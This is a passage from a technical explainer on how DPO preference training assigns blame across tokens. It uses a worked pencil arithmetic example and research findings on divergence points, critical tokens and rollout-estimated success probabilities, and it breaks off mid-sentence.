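# Where two responses first differ and where one goes wrong: assigning blame in preference pairs

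## What is a preference pair, and which tokens does training on it change?

Preference training comes late in building a language model, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing and, usually, to follow instructions from worked examples. Developers take two responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjust the model so that the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. They do this to make models more helpful and less harmful, and to improve them at mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

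The label "better" or "worse" applies to a whole response. A worse solution to a mathematics problem may contain ten correct lines and one wrong subtraction, and the label doesn't identify the error. The training rule still has to lower the probability of something in that solution. Which words it lowers depends on how a model produces text and on what the rule adds up.

A language model reads and writes tokens: short pieces of text such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, a number or a punctuation mark. It generates text autoregressively, which means one token at a time. Given the prompt and everything written so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the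 product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the response, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before that token, and $\pi$ is the model. Each term is the probability of a token given the text before it, so a word that appears twice, in the same text or in two different texts, has two different terms.

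### Preference pairs and a running example

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and one labelled rejected (worse). In the original recipe, the model being trained writes both responses and a person picks the better one. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most popular datasets today are synthetic, with a strong model rating the outputs of other models. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion. None of these recipes requires anyone to mark where the rejected response goes wrong.

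An invented problem illustrates the difficulty. Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. A teacher gives 8 pencils away and ties the rest in pairs. How many pairs are there? The answer is 14. Below are one chosen response and four rejected ones, each of which would form a separate preference pair with the chosen response. The divergence point is the first token at which the two responses in a pair differ, and the first false step is the earliest step that a reader would mark as wrong.

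| Response | Text | Divergence point | First false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | First, find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 28. 28 / 2 = 14. | | none |
| Rejected A | Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 26. 26 / 2 = 13. | "Let's" | 36 − 8 = 26 |
| Rejected B | Per box: 12 − 8 = 4. 4 × 3 = 12. 12 / 2 = 6. | "Per" | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Rejected C | First, find the total: 3 × 12 = 34. 34 − 8 = 26. 26 / 2 = 13. | "34" | 3 × 12 = 34 |
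| Rejected D | Let's find the total: 3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 8 = 26. No, 36 − 8 = 28. 28 / 2 = 12. | "Let's" | 36 − 8 = 26 |

In B, the first step subtracts correctly (12 − 8 is 4), but it is false because it takes 8 pencils out of every box, when the teacher gave away 8 in all. The opening words "Per box" are not yet a mistake, because someone could go box by box, take all 8 pencils from one of them, and get 4 + 12 + 12 = 28. In D, the response corrects its first false step, so the answer goes wrong only at the division.

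For counting purposes, take each word, number and sign as one token. (Real tokenizers vary. One that splits numbers into digits would put C's divergence point at the "4" of "34", after a "3" that both responses share.)

### The DPO loss, token by token

The most widely known loss for such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Before it, developers usually trained a separate reward model on the human choices, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward without letting it drift far from where it began. The 2023 paper starts from the known solution to that second problem. For the best possible model, the reward of a response equals $\beta$ times the log of a ratio (its probability under that model, divided by its probability under the starting model) plus a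 term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the extra term drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model directly:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(y^w) - R(y^l)]\big), \quad \text{where } R(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The chosen response is $y^w$ and the rejected one is $y^l$. $R(y)$ is called the log-ratio of a response $y$ because a difference of two logs is the log of a ratio. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from just before preference training. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ sets how closely the model should stay to its reference. The loss falls when the chosen response gains probability,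 relative to the reference, faster than the rejected one does.

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens, each log-ratio is a sum too. Write $c_t$ for the prompt together with the response's tokens before position $t$, and $a_t$ for the contribution of the single token at that position:

$$a_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$, which researchers call the margin, is then

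$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t} a_t^w - \sum_{t} a_t^l\right)$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, has one weight for the whole pair, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. At the start of training the model and its reference are identical, so every $a_t$ is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is one half. As the margin grows the weight shrinks towards zero. Within a pair, though, it is the same for every token. The loss pushes each chosen token up and each rejected token down with the same coefficient, whether the token is "Let's", a correct "36" or the false "26".

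Tokens with equal coefficients can still change by different amounts, because an update's effect on a token's probability depends on the token's context and on parameters that all tokens share (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same token-by-token form by treating each token as a separate action in reinforcement learning, so that $\beta a_t$ becomes the reward for that token. They then altered the salary and the seniority of the position in a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and found that a DPO-trained model's token rewards changed mainly at the altered words. The demonstration was qualitative and used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with errors planted in otherwise identical text. It suggests that a model can gain some knowledge of where errors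 lie from many whole-response labels, but it does not show that the update from any single pair is more selective.

### Why the shared prefix drops out

Call the divergence point position $k$. The tokens before it are the shared prefix. At each of those positions the two responses have the same token after the same context, so the model assigns it the same probability in both, and so does the reference. Hence $a_t^w = a_t^l$ for every $t < k$, at every moment of training, and the subtraction removes these terms:

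$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t \ge k} a_t^w - \sum_{t \ge k} a_t^l\right)$$

The cancellation is exact for both the values and the gradients. An appendix to *TAB-PO* by Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) contains the same derivation. The cancellation removes the first ten tokens of rejected C, "First, find the total: 3 × 12 =", but nothing from A, B and D, because they differ from the chosen response at the first word.

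Masking the shared prefix means setting its terms to zero before computing the loss. Because these terms already sum to zero in plain DPO, masking them doesn't change the loss or the update, apart from rounding and any randomness in the computation.

The prefix's probability can still change, because all tokens depend on the same parameters and an update that changes a later token's probability also changes those of earlier tokens. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes two responses that differ only in their last token, using a simplified model where only the final layer learns. The model's internal states are identical for both responses up to that token. The longer the shared prefix, the more likely the update from the last token is to change the prefix's probability enough that the total probabilities of both responses rise together or fall together.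 Masking the prefix would not prevent this, because the update comes from the tokens that differ.

One team did mask the prefix and reported better results. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chains of reasoning from a tree search, whose branches naturally share their openings. They zeroed the shared tokens so that training would concentrate on the parts that differ. They added the mask last, on top of several other changes, and the accuracies before and after it were:

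| Benchmark | Without mask | With mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Instruction following, Chinese | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Instruction following, English | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Instruction following, other languages | 78.1 | 79.1 |

Four scores rose and three fell. If the algebra above is right, the DPO part of the loss cannot have caused any of these changes. The same holds for the team's variant of DPO, which allows for mislabelled pairs, because it depends only on the same margin. But by then their loss also included an ordinary supervised term, weighted equally with the DPO term, to stop the model from forgetting its earlier fine-tuning. If the mask also covered that term, it removed supervised training on the opening of each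 solution, which does change the training. Otherwise the differences are probably variation between runs. The table has one figure per setting, and the drop on AIME amounts to about one of its 60 questions. Either way, the result is poor evidence that plain DPO wastes effort on the shared prefix. Yin and colleagues also picked rejected paths with as short a shared opening as possible, because they thought heavy overlap harms DPO. They may well be right, given the drift in total probabilities described above, but a prefix mask does not fix that problem.

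### Losses that divide by length

The cancellation depends on both responses having the same coefficient, and many current training runs break that condition. With summed log-ratios, the margin tends to grow with the number of tokens, so a difference in length can look like a difference in quality. To avoid this, some developers divide each response's sum by its length. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports doing so with 150,000 to 260,000 preference pairs, and *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the same form. Others keep the plain sum, as in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes experiments with both.

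After the division, a remainder of the shared prefix stays in the margin:

$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y^w|} - \frac{1}{|y^l|}\right)\sum_{t<k} a_t$$

The remainder is zero only if the two responses are equally long (or if the log-ratios of the prefix sum to zero). Suppose the responses share their first 20 tokens, and the chosen one has 40 tokens in all and the rejected one 100. Leaving $\beta$ aside, each later token of the chosen response has a coefficient of 0.025, each later token of the rejected response has −0.010, and each shared token has 0.015. So the loss pushes the shared tokens up 60 percent as strongly as the later tokens of the chosen response, only because the chosen response is shorter. If the chosen response were longer, the sign would flip, and the loss would push the shared tokens down even though the better response also uses them.

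Here a mask does matter, and its effect depends on the divisor. If the developer zeroes the prefix but still divides by the full lengths, the mask removes the remainder and leaves the other coefficients alone. If the divisor counts only unmasked tokens, the later tokens also gain weight. In the example, their coefficients rise from 1/40 to 1/20 in the chosen response and from 1/100 to 1/80 in the rejected one. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning on single responses, where there is no pair and so no cancellation. Masking a prefix there reduces the length by which the loss is divided, so each remaining token gets more weight.

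### Identical words after the divergence point

Rejected C matches the chosen response again soon after they diverge. Of its fourteen tokens from "34" onwards, nine are the same token in the same position as in the chosen response, including the minus sign, the 8 and the equals signs. The gradients don't cancel exactly for any of these nine, because the text before them differs. The probability of "8" after "3 × 12 = 36. 36 −" has a different gradient from the probability of "8" after "3 × 12 = 34. 34 −". Yin and colleagues' drawing of their mask shows a similar case. The words "answer is:" appear in both responses after they diverge, but the value attached to "answer" is 10.51 in the chosen response and 6.21 in the rejected one.

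DPO's updates to a step that appears in both responses don't cancel exactly, but they may roughly cancel when the preceding contexts are nearly alike. The correct step 3 × 12 = 36 follows "Let's find the total:" in rejected A and "First, find the total:" in the chosen response. DPO lowers the step's probability after the first opening and raises it after the second. If the model treats the openings as equivalent, the two updates will be opposite in direction and similar in size, but any difference between them can still make the correct step less likely.

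Experiments on real data suggest that the gradient left over from common tokens is not negligible. Saini and colleagues counted tokens in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1 percent of all response tokens and 85.9 percent of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. With the Qwen tokenizer, these are mostly function words and punctuation. When the team dropped all such frequent tokens from the DPO sum for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, its length-controlled win rate on the chatbot benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.7 to 52.8 percent. Dropping them also made the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses less similar in direction at every checkpoint measured. This fits the idea that the gradients from common words oppose each other but don't fully cancel.

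*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism intervention, reports a similar test with the opposite outcome. Zeroing every token that a pair has in common, on both sides, lowered a score on its sycophancy benchmark from 92.31 to 87.91 compared with the paper's own method, and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. This mask removes whatever a given pair shares, including content words, while the other test's mask removes a fixed list of common words. The baselines also differ, so the two results don't settle whether dropping shared words helps in general. They do indicate that shared words after the divergence point take part in training, whereas in plain DPO those before it do not.

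### Four places to put the penalty

Plain DPO therefore lowers everything in the rejected response from the divergence point on, and the obvious alternative is to lower less. Give each rejected token a weight $w_t$ of 0 or 1:

$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t \ge k} a_t^w - \sum_{t \ge k} w_t\, a_t^l\right)$$

Both sums begin at the divergence point, and this is deliberate. A developer who removed the shared prefix from the rejected side alone would leave the chosen side's copy with nothing to cancel it, and training would push the common opening up. With that settled, there are four natural choices for the weights:

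- The whole rejected suffix, where every weight is 1. The rejected suffix is everything in the rejected response from the divergence point on, and this is plain DPO. In rejected A the penalty covers all 23 tokens, 15 of which come before the false "26".
- The divergence point only. In A this is the word "Let's". A divergence-point loss in the strict sense also drops the rest of the chosen response, so that it compares "First" with "Let's" and nothing else. (Some versions compare the first differing steps rather than single tokens.)
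- The first false step only. In A this is "36 − 8 = 26".
- Everything from the first false step on. In A this is "36 − 8 = 26. 26 / 2 = 13.", which includes a division that is correct given the number it starts from.

The choice of which tokens to penalize matters more for some pairs than for others. In C, the divergence point lies inside the first false step, and the shared tokens "3 × 12 =" have already dropped out. Penalizing the divergence point or the first false step therefore lowers only "34", and the two broader penalties cover the same fourteen tokens. In B, a divergence-point penalty lowers "Per" but not 12 − 8 = 4. In D, all four penalties cover different tokens. A penalty on the first false step lowers a slip that the response later corrects and misses 28 / 2 = 12, the step that makes the answer wrong. A penalty on everything from the slip onward includes 28 / 2 = 12, but it also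 lowers the correction, 36 − 8 = 28.

A divergence point is also easier to find than the first false step. A few lines of code can find it by comparing the two responses token by token, while finding the first false step takes a person, a program or another model that can check the reasoning.

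## What counts as the point where a response goes wrong?

A developer who wants to penalize only the mistake in a rejected response has to decide what counts as the mistake. In rejected D, it could be the corrected slip, 36 − 8 = 26, or the final division. Researchers use at least three definitions, sometimes under confusingly similar names.

One possible point is the first false step, the earliest that a reader would mark as wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the text before it. Later steps, such as 26 / 2 = 13 in rejected A, build on the error, so it is unclear whether they count as correct on their own. Jia and colleagues therefore label partial responses rather than single steps. A partial response is wrong if it contains any error, so every continuation of it is wrong too.

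Under a definition based on collapse, a response goes wrong where the model loses its chance of reaching the correct answer. This point depends on the model instead of a reader's judgment, and the text there may contain nothing false. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, describe the point as the first step at which the reasoning enters a "wrong state", from which it can no longer reach the answer.

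A decisive error is one that the response never repairs and that therefore causes the wrong outcome. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule when it has a language model read failed solutions and mark the "first critical error". The error must be a factual mistake or a logical fallacy that disrupts the current line of reasoning, and no later step may correct or dispute it. In D, 36 − 8 = 26 doesn't count because a later step uses the correct value, 28, so the first critical error is 28 / 2 = 12.

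*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a narrower target, the earliest wrong commitment that substantially restricts the later reasoning, such as a bad assumption or an unjustified leap. It distinguishes these from minor arithmetic slips. By that standard, 36 − 8 = 26 might not count, even in A, where it makes the final answer wrong.

### Success probability

The collapse definition needs a number. Write $V_t$ for the success probability after token $t$, which is the chance that the model, continuing from there, reaches a correct final answer:

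$$V_t = \Pr(\text{correct final answer} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

$V_0$ is the model's success rate on the problem before it has written anything. When the response is finished, $V$ is 1 or 0. The effect of a single token is the change $V_t - V_{t-1}$, and over a failed response these changes add up to $-V_0$. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define each step's share of responsibility as its drop in $V$ divided by $V_0$. The shares therefore sum to one, and a step that raises $V$ has a negative share.

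Before the model picks a token, its success probability is an average over all the tokens it might pick:

$$V_{t-1} = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid x, y_{<t})\, V(y_{<t}, a)$$

So a drop in $V$ compares a token with what the model would otherwise have written. If the model writes a token with probability $p$, the drop equals $1-p$ times the difference between the average success probability after the alternatives and the success probability after that token, so it can't exceed $1-p$. A mistake that the model makes 99 percent of the time therefore lowers $V$ by at most 0.01, however serious it is. $V$ drops earlier instead, at the tokens that led the model to where it makes the mistake. If the model makes the mistake almost regardless of what came before, $V$ is low from the first word.

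### The definitions applied to the running example

The values below are invented for illustration. They show $V$ after selected points in three of the rejected responses to the pencil problem.

| Response | Illustrative success probability |
|---|---|
| A | start 0.70; "Let's" 0.72; "3 × 12 = 36" 0.80; "36 − 8 = 26" 0.15; the next "26" 0.00 |
| B | start 0.70; "Per" 0.30; "box: 12" 0.30; "−" 0.10; "8 = 4" 0.10; "4 ×" 0.00 |
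| D | start 0.70; "Let's" 0.72; "3 × 12 = 36" 0.80; "36 − 8 = 26" 0.15; "No" 0.75; "36 − 8 = 28" 0.93; "28 / 2 =" 0.93; "12" 0.00 |

A and D have the same text up to the false 26, so they have the same $V$ there. That value is 0.15 rather than zero because this imaginary model writes "No" after the slip one time in five, which raises its success probability to 0.75. Otherwise it continues with 26 and has no chance of success (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.15).

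$V$ falls from 0.70 to 0.30 at B's opening, "Per box", before the response contains any error, because most continuations from there take 8 pencils out of every box. $V$ reaches zero only at the multiplication sign, because until then the model could still have added the other two boxes.

The critical token is the one after which $V$ falls to about zero and stays there. It need not be the token with the largest drop, so the table lists both.

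| Response | First false step | Largest drop in V | Critical token | Decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 − 8 = 26 | "26", ending that step | "26", opening the next step | 36 − 8 = 26 |
| B | 12 − 8 = 4 | "Per" | "×" in 4 × 3 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| D | 36 − 8 = 26 | "12", the final answer | "12", the final answer | 28 / 2 = 12 |

The largest drop occurs at the divergence point only in B. In A and D, the divergence point is "Let's", which barely changes $V$.

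### Estimating V with rollouts

Researchers can't read $V$ directly from a model, so they estimate it by cutting a response off after some token, having the model finish it many times, and counting the correct answers. Each completion is called a rollout.

With 64 rollouts, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{V(1-V)/64}$, or about 0.06 when $V$ is 0.5. The difference between two neighbouring tokens has a larger error, about 0.09, because both estimates are noisy. A drop from 0.70 to 0.30 at "Per" would stand out clearly, but detecting the rise from 0.70 to 0.72 at "Let's" with reasonable confidence would take roughly 4,000 rollouts at each position.

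An estimate of zero is uncertain too. If $V$ is really 0.02, all 64 rollouts fail 27 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, 64 failures out of 64 rule out only values of $V$ above about 0.046.

Testing every token in a long response also produces false alarms. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to control for this in *Cliff Tokens*. They ran 64 rollouts from every token in 1,610 responses by seven open models, and called a token a cliff if the estimated drop exceeded 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors. In practice this threshold was between 0.18 and 0.24. (Pivotal token search, a way of building preference pairs, uses a fixed threshold of 0.2.) But if the true $V$ stays at 0.5 throughout, noise alone still makes about one in 300 tokens count as a cliff, and many solutions are longer than that.

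A drop can't exceed $1-p$, which suggests that many of the cliffs are false alarms. Ko and colleagues found that the model had written some cliff tokens with a probability above 99 percent, and they treat these as a separate type of failure. The true drop at such a token can't be more than 0.01, so a measured drop of 0.18 must come from noise or from an artefact of restarting the response. These tokens made up 9 to 22 percent of the cliffs in the three Llama models and 30 to 48 percent in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

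The team's follow-up fits this reading. They drew new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed response. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, keeping the cliff token lowered the success rate by 0.20 to 0.32 for the Llama models, but only by 0.09 to 0.15 for the others. The drops are therefore real on average, but any single flagged token may not mark a real drop.

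### Critical tokens and visible errors

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) first compared collapse with visible error in *Critical Tokens Matter*. Using the base version of Llama 3 8B, they took 100 failed responses to training problems from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 100 from MATH (competition problems). They ran 64 rollouts from every token and looked for the first token that met two conditions: no rollout from it succeeded, and fewer than 5 percent succeeded from each later token. They found such a token in 199 of the 200 responses. In the remaining response, the best candidate met only the first condition.

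That such tokens exist is no surprise. Every failed response ends with $V$ at zero, so there must be a point from which it stays there. The more interesting result is where that point lies relative to the token that human annotators marked as the error:

| Type of error | Same token | Critical token before the error | Critical token after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: calculation | 26 | 17 | 17 |
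| GSM8K: missing step | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K: misunderstanding | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| GSM8K: degeneration | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **GSM8K: all** | **35** | **33** | **32** |
| MATH: calculation | 11 | 30 | 13 |
| MATH: missing step | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| MATH: misunderstanding | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| MATH: degeneration | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| **MATH: all** | **13** | **56** | **31** |

The critical token differed from the marked error in 65 percent of the GSM8K cases and 87 percent of the MATH cases. Agreement was highest, though still below half, for miscalculations in school problems, where a single number is wrong.

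These percentages probably overstate the disagreement. A critical token one place before the wrong number counts as a mismatch, even though a loss on whole steps would not distinguish between the two. The measured position can also shift by a few tokens in either direction, because 64 rollouts aren't enough to distinguish 0.02 from zero.

Lin and colleagues also kept the text before the critical token, forbade the model to write that token, and let it continue. About 30 percent of single attempts succeeded, and over 90 percent of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. With the critical token kept, the success rate was zero by definition. In one example, the critical token was "owed", and writing "paid" instead made a correct answer much more likely.

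The 90 percent figure follows almost directly from the definition. The critical token is the first one from which $V$ stays near zero, so normally at least one of the 64 rollouts from the token before it had succeeded. The 30 percent figure is more informative, but it depends on banning the critical token. When Ko and colleagues restarted responses just before the critical token without banning it, only 5 to 15 percent of the attempts succeeded on GSM1K (a newer set of school problems) and 5 to 10 percent on MATH500. They used different models and counted a response with no critical token as zero, but the averaging formula predicts a gap of this size. If $V$ is 0.10 and the model writes the critical token two thirds of the time, banning it raises the success rate to 0.30.

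Much of the drop in $V$ usually happens before the point where it reaches zero. Restarting before the first cliff succeeded more often than restarting before the critical token in 18 of the 19 settings that Ko and colleagues could compare. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, the success rate was 43 percent when restarting before the first cliff and 12 percent when restarting before the critical token.

Measuring all this takes a lot of computation, which grows with the square of the response's length because each token needs its own set of completions. Lin and colleagues estimate that it takes about 580,000 extra tokens per GSM8K response and 7.6 million per MATH response. For their training method, cDPO, they used an estimate that takes less computation.

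### Why the collapse can come before or after the error

In rejected A, the critical token comes after the visible error because the model could still have corrected that error. $V$ drops sharply at the false 26, but it reaches zero only when the response uses that number. A model that checks its work more often would keep some chance of success for longer.

The opposite order is easiest to see in B with a weaker model. Suppose this model always subtracts 8 from every box once it has written "Per". Then $V$ is zero immediately after "Per", so this harmless word is the critical token, several tokens before anything false. The text is the same as before, so the change comes only from the model's ability to continue it.

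So the split between "before" and "after" in the 2024 data depends heavily on the model. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B base correctly answered 56.4 percent of GSM8K problems and 16.8 percent of MATH500 problems. On the harder dataset, it would often have lost its chance of reaching the right answer before writing anything false, which may explain why 56 of the 100 critical tokens came before the error. But ten of those 56 responses were cases of degeneration, where the text breaks down and an error token has little meaning.

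Stronger models recover more often. Ko and colleagues found that among responses with at least one cliff, 23 percent still ended correctly for Llama 3.2 1B and 35 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen3, the share rose from 28 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 52 percent at 8 billion. In stronger models, more critical tokens should therefore come after the visible error. But the mismatch arises in models of any strength whenever a choice that isn't an error makes failure likely or a visible error remains repairable.

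### Evidence from newer models

For mathematics, Ko and colleagues give one worked comparison and no new count. Qwen3-4B was solving a problem from AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students. $V$ fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at a later one. Neither token was the miscalculated value, 443. Then the model wrote "But wait", $V$ rose to 0.80, and the response ended with the correct answer.

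Rises like this make the collapse harder to define for models that reason at length. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, handle them by looking ahead. At each step they take the highest $V$ at that step or any later one:

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The collapse is the first step at which $V^*$ is 0.1 or less. Some failures have no such point. For Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics, the largest group of failures never had a $V$ above 0.1, even before the first word. In another group, $V^*$ never fell that low, so the response was still recoverable at the last point measured. Among the failures that collapsed partway, the median collapse came 70 percent of the way through the response for the smaller model and 75 percent for the larger one.

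*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows a similar pattern in failed Qwen3-4B responses to AIME 2026. In the examples it plots, $V$ is high at first, then drops sharply and stays low. By contrast, *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) finds that the first invalid segment usually comes early and 43.5 percent of failed responses have only one invalid segment. Together these results suggest that many responses remain recoverable long after their first error.

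That conclusion is tentative, because the models and problems differ. Yang and colleagues, for instance, had Gemini 2.5 Pro locate the first error in failed solutions to very hard problems, and more than 60 percent of those first errors came after the 50th step. Noise may also make the collapse in the Qwen3 data look later than it was. Subhnil and colleagues often used eight rollouts per point, and one lucky success in eight is enough to put $V^*$ above the threshold.

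The most direct recent test used coding agents, models that fix software bugs through a series of actions such as reading files, editing them and running tests. Shen and colleagues restarted Qwen3.6-27B from many points in 47 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs with tests. They also had four language models, including GPT-6 Astra, mark the first mistake in each run. Then they measured $V$ just before and just after the marked steps. $V$ did not drop at 64 of 95 steps, and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only 4. A human annotator did somewhat better, but $V$ still did not drop at 5 of the 10 human-marked steps they measured.

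Of the four models' 162 labels, 67 marked a step before the largest drop, 7 marked the step where it occurred, and 88 marked a later step. The largest drop often came at an ordinary action, much like "Per" in B. In one run, the agent searched for a file and turned to the wrong class, and its successes fell from 9 in 32 restarts to none.

Some of the disagreement is not about causes. Leaving aside two near-duplicates, even the two labelling models that agreed most often chose the same answer in only 21 of 57 runs. Many measurements used 16 restarts on each side of a step, which leaves a standard error of up to 0.18 in the difference, so some of the 64 steps may have had a small real drop. A step here is also a whole action rather than a token. Still, the 2024 finding that visible errors and lost chances often occur in different places holds up on a much stronger model and a different kind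 of task.

Shen and colleagues also question whether a response always goes wrong at a single point. In 17 of the 47 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the total decline in $V$, while in the other 30 the decline was spread over several steps. When they simulated their procedure on the measured curves, with about 276 restarts per run, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time.

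### Real errors that leave V unchanged

A flat $V$ does not prove that a marked error was harmless. Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. The model compared its own failed solutions with a reference solution and marked the first critical error. Continuing from just before that error gave an average success rate of 0.0726 percent, and continuing from just after it gave 0.0713 percent. The numbers of problems solved at least once were 31 and 29. (The percentages look too low for those counts if each problem had only 32 rollouts, but both measures show almost no change.)

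Yet replacing the marked step with a better one raised the success rate to 1.56 percent. The model wrote the replacement with access to the reference solution, and the team later used such replacements for training. The step clearly mattered, but $V$ barely changed because the model was almost certain to fail anyway, through this mistake or another.

Jia and colleagues object to rollout-based labels on related grounds. A step's score reflects what the model does afterwards, so it can be a poor guide to whether the step is correct. A low $V$ can help in choosing what to penalize by revealing a bad choice that no reader would mark as false, but it reveals almost nothing on problems the model nearly always fails. $V$ also changes as the model trains. Once the model has learned to go box by box correctly, "Per" no longer lowers $V$, while 12 − 8 = 4 is still the first false step in B.

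## How often do responses part on harmless wording?

Rejected A first differs from the chosen response at "Let's", a word that has nothing to do with its mistake. A loss on the divergence point mostly trains the model on wording if most preference pairs resemble A, and on the error if most resemble C. There seems to be no published count for preference pairs. The closest figures come from comparing two models' choices of the next token, where slightly more than half of the differences were harmless.

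### Differences between a small and a large model

These figures are a by-product of an attempt to run models more cheaply. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, wanted a small model to write most of a solution and a large model to step in only where the small one would go astray. To do that, they had to find out which differences between the two models matter. They used two versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, and labelled the differences as follows:

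1. The large model writes a full response by greedy decoding, which means that it always takes its most probable token.
2. The small model reads this response and predicts the next token at every position. Positions where it agrees with the large model need no further work.
3. Where the two disagree, the team inserts the small model's token and lets the large model continue to the end of the sentence.
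4. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new sentence with the original. It labels the difference "divergent" if it changes the meaning, reasoning, logic or conclusion, and "neutral" otherwise.

In the paper's illustration, replacing "Let's" with "Let us" is a neutral change. In a divergent example, one sentence describes 9999² as hard and proposes rewriting it, while the other gives a value immediately.

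| Task | Tokens compared | Different | Divergent | Neutral share of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.9 million | 6.8% | 2.8% | 58% |
| Code | 3.2 million | 10.3% | 4.7% | 54% |
| Question answering | 1.4 million | 20.2% | 9.7% | 52% |
| All | 7.6 million | 10.8% | 4.9% | 54% |

A judge that sees only one sentence could miss wording that causes an error later. Fu and colleagues checked for this on 17 competition problems that the large model had solved. They let the small model choose the token wherever the labels allowed it, and the mixed responses still solved 16. (The paper gives 3 percent as the small model's share of the tokens, but given the rates in the table, this is presumably the large model's share.) The sample is small, but the result suggests that most of the neutral differences were harmless.

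Another test supports the distinction between neutral and divergent tokens. The team trained a small network to decide at each token whether to call the large model. The combined system scored 55 percent on AIME competition problems when the network learned only from divergent tokens, but 40 percent when it learned from all differing tokens, even though the large model wrote slightly more of the text in the second case. Calling the large model over harmless wording left fewer calls for tokens where it would have helped more.

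The 54 percent doesn't carry over directly to preference pairs. A token that starts a different but valid method is also labeled "divergent", so fewer than 46 percent of the differences introduce a mistake. But the large model writes the rest of each sentence, and it may recover from a choice when the small model could not have. The effect of a token depends on which model continues, as with the success probability of "Per" in rejected B.

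The comparison also returns to the large model's text after every difference, whereas the two responses in a preference pair diverge once and then continue separately. Greedy decoding also leaves out random sampling, the usual reason two responses from the same model differ. Sampling adds differences wherever several words would do, and many of those should be harmless. But Fu and colleagues found that the small model's average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 3.8 times as high at divergent tokens as elsewhere, so sampling would also produce more differences at the points where the choice of token changes the reasoning. It is unclear which effect is larger. The figures apply best to pairs in which a large model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response, as in the Olmo 3 data.

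With those reservations, the models in the mathematics row differed about once every 15 tokens, and about once every 35 tokens in a way that changed the reasoning. If the differences were spread evenly, the first one would come, on average, about 20 tokens before the first that changed the reasoning.

### Correct solutions part early too

Two solutions can also take different routes without either being wrong. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same problems in seven languages and studied pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer. They scored the similarity of individual steps with a multilingual model that turns sentences into vectors. For each step of the English solution, they found the most similar step anywhere in the other solution. They defined the branch point as the first English step whose best match scored below a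 threshold.

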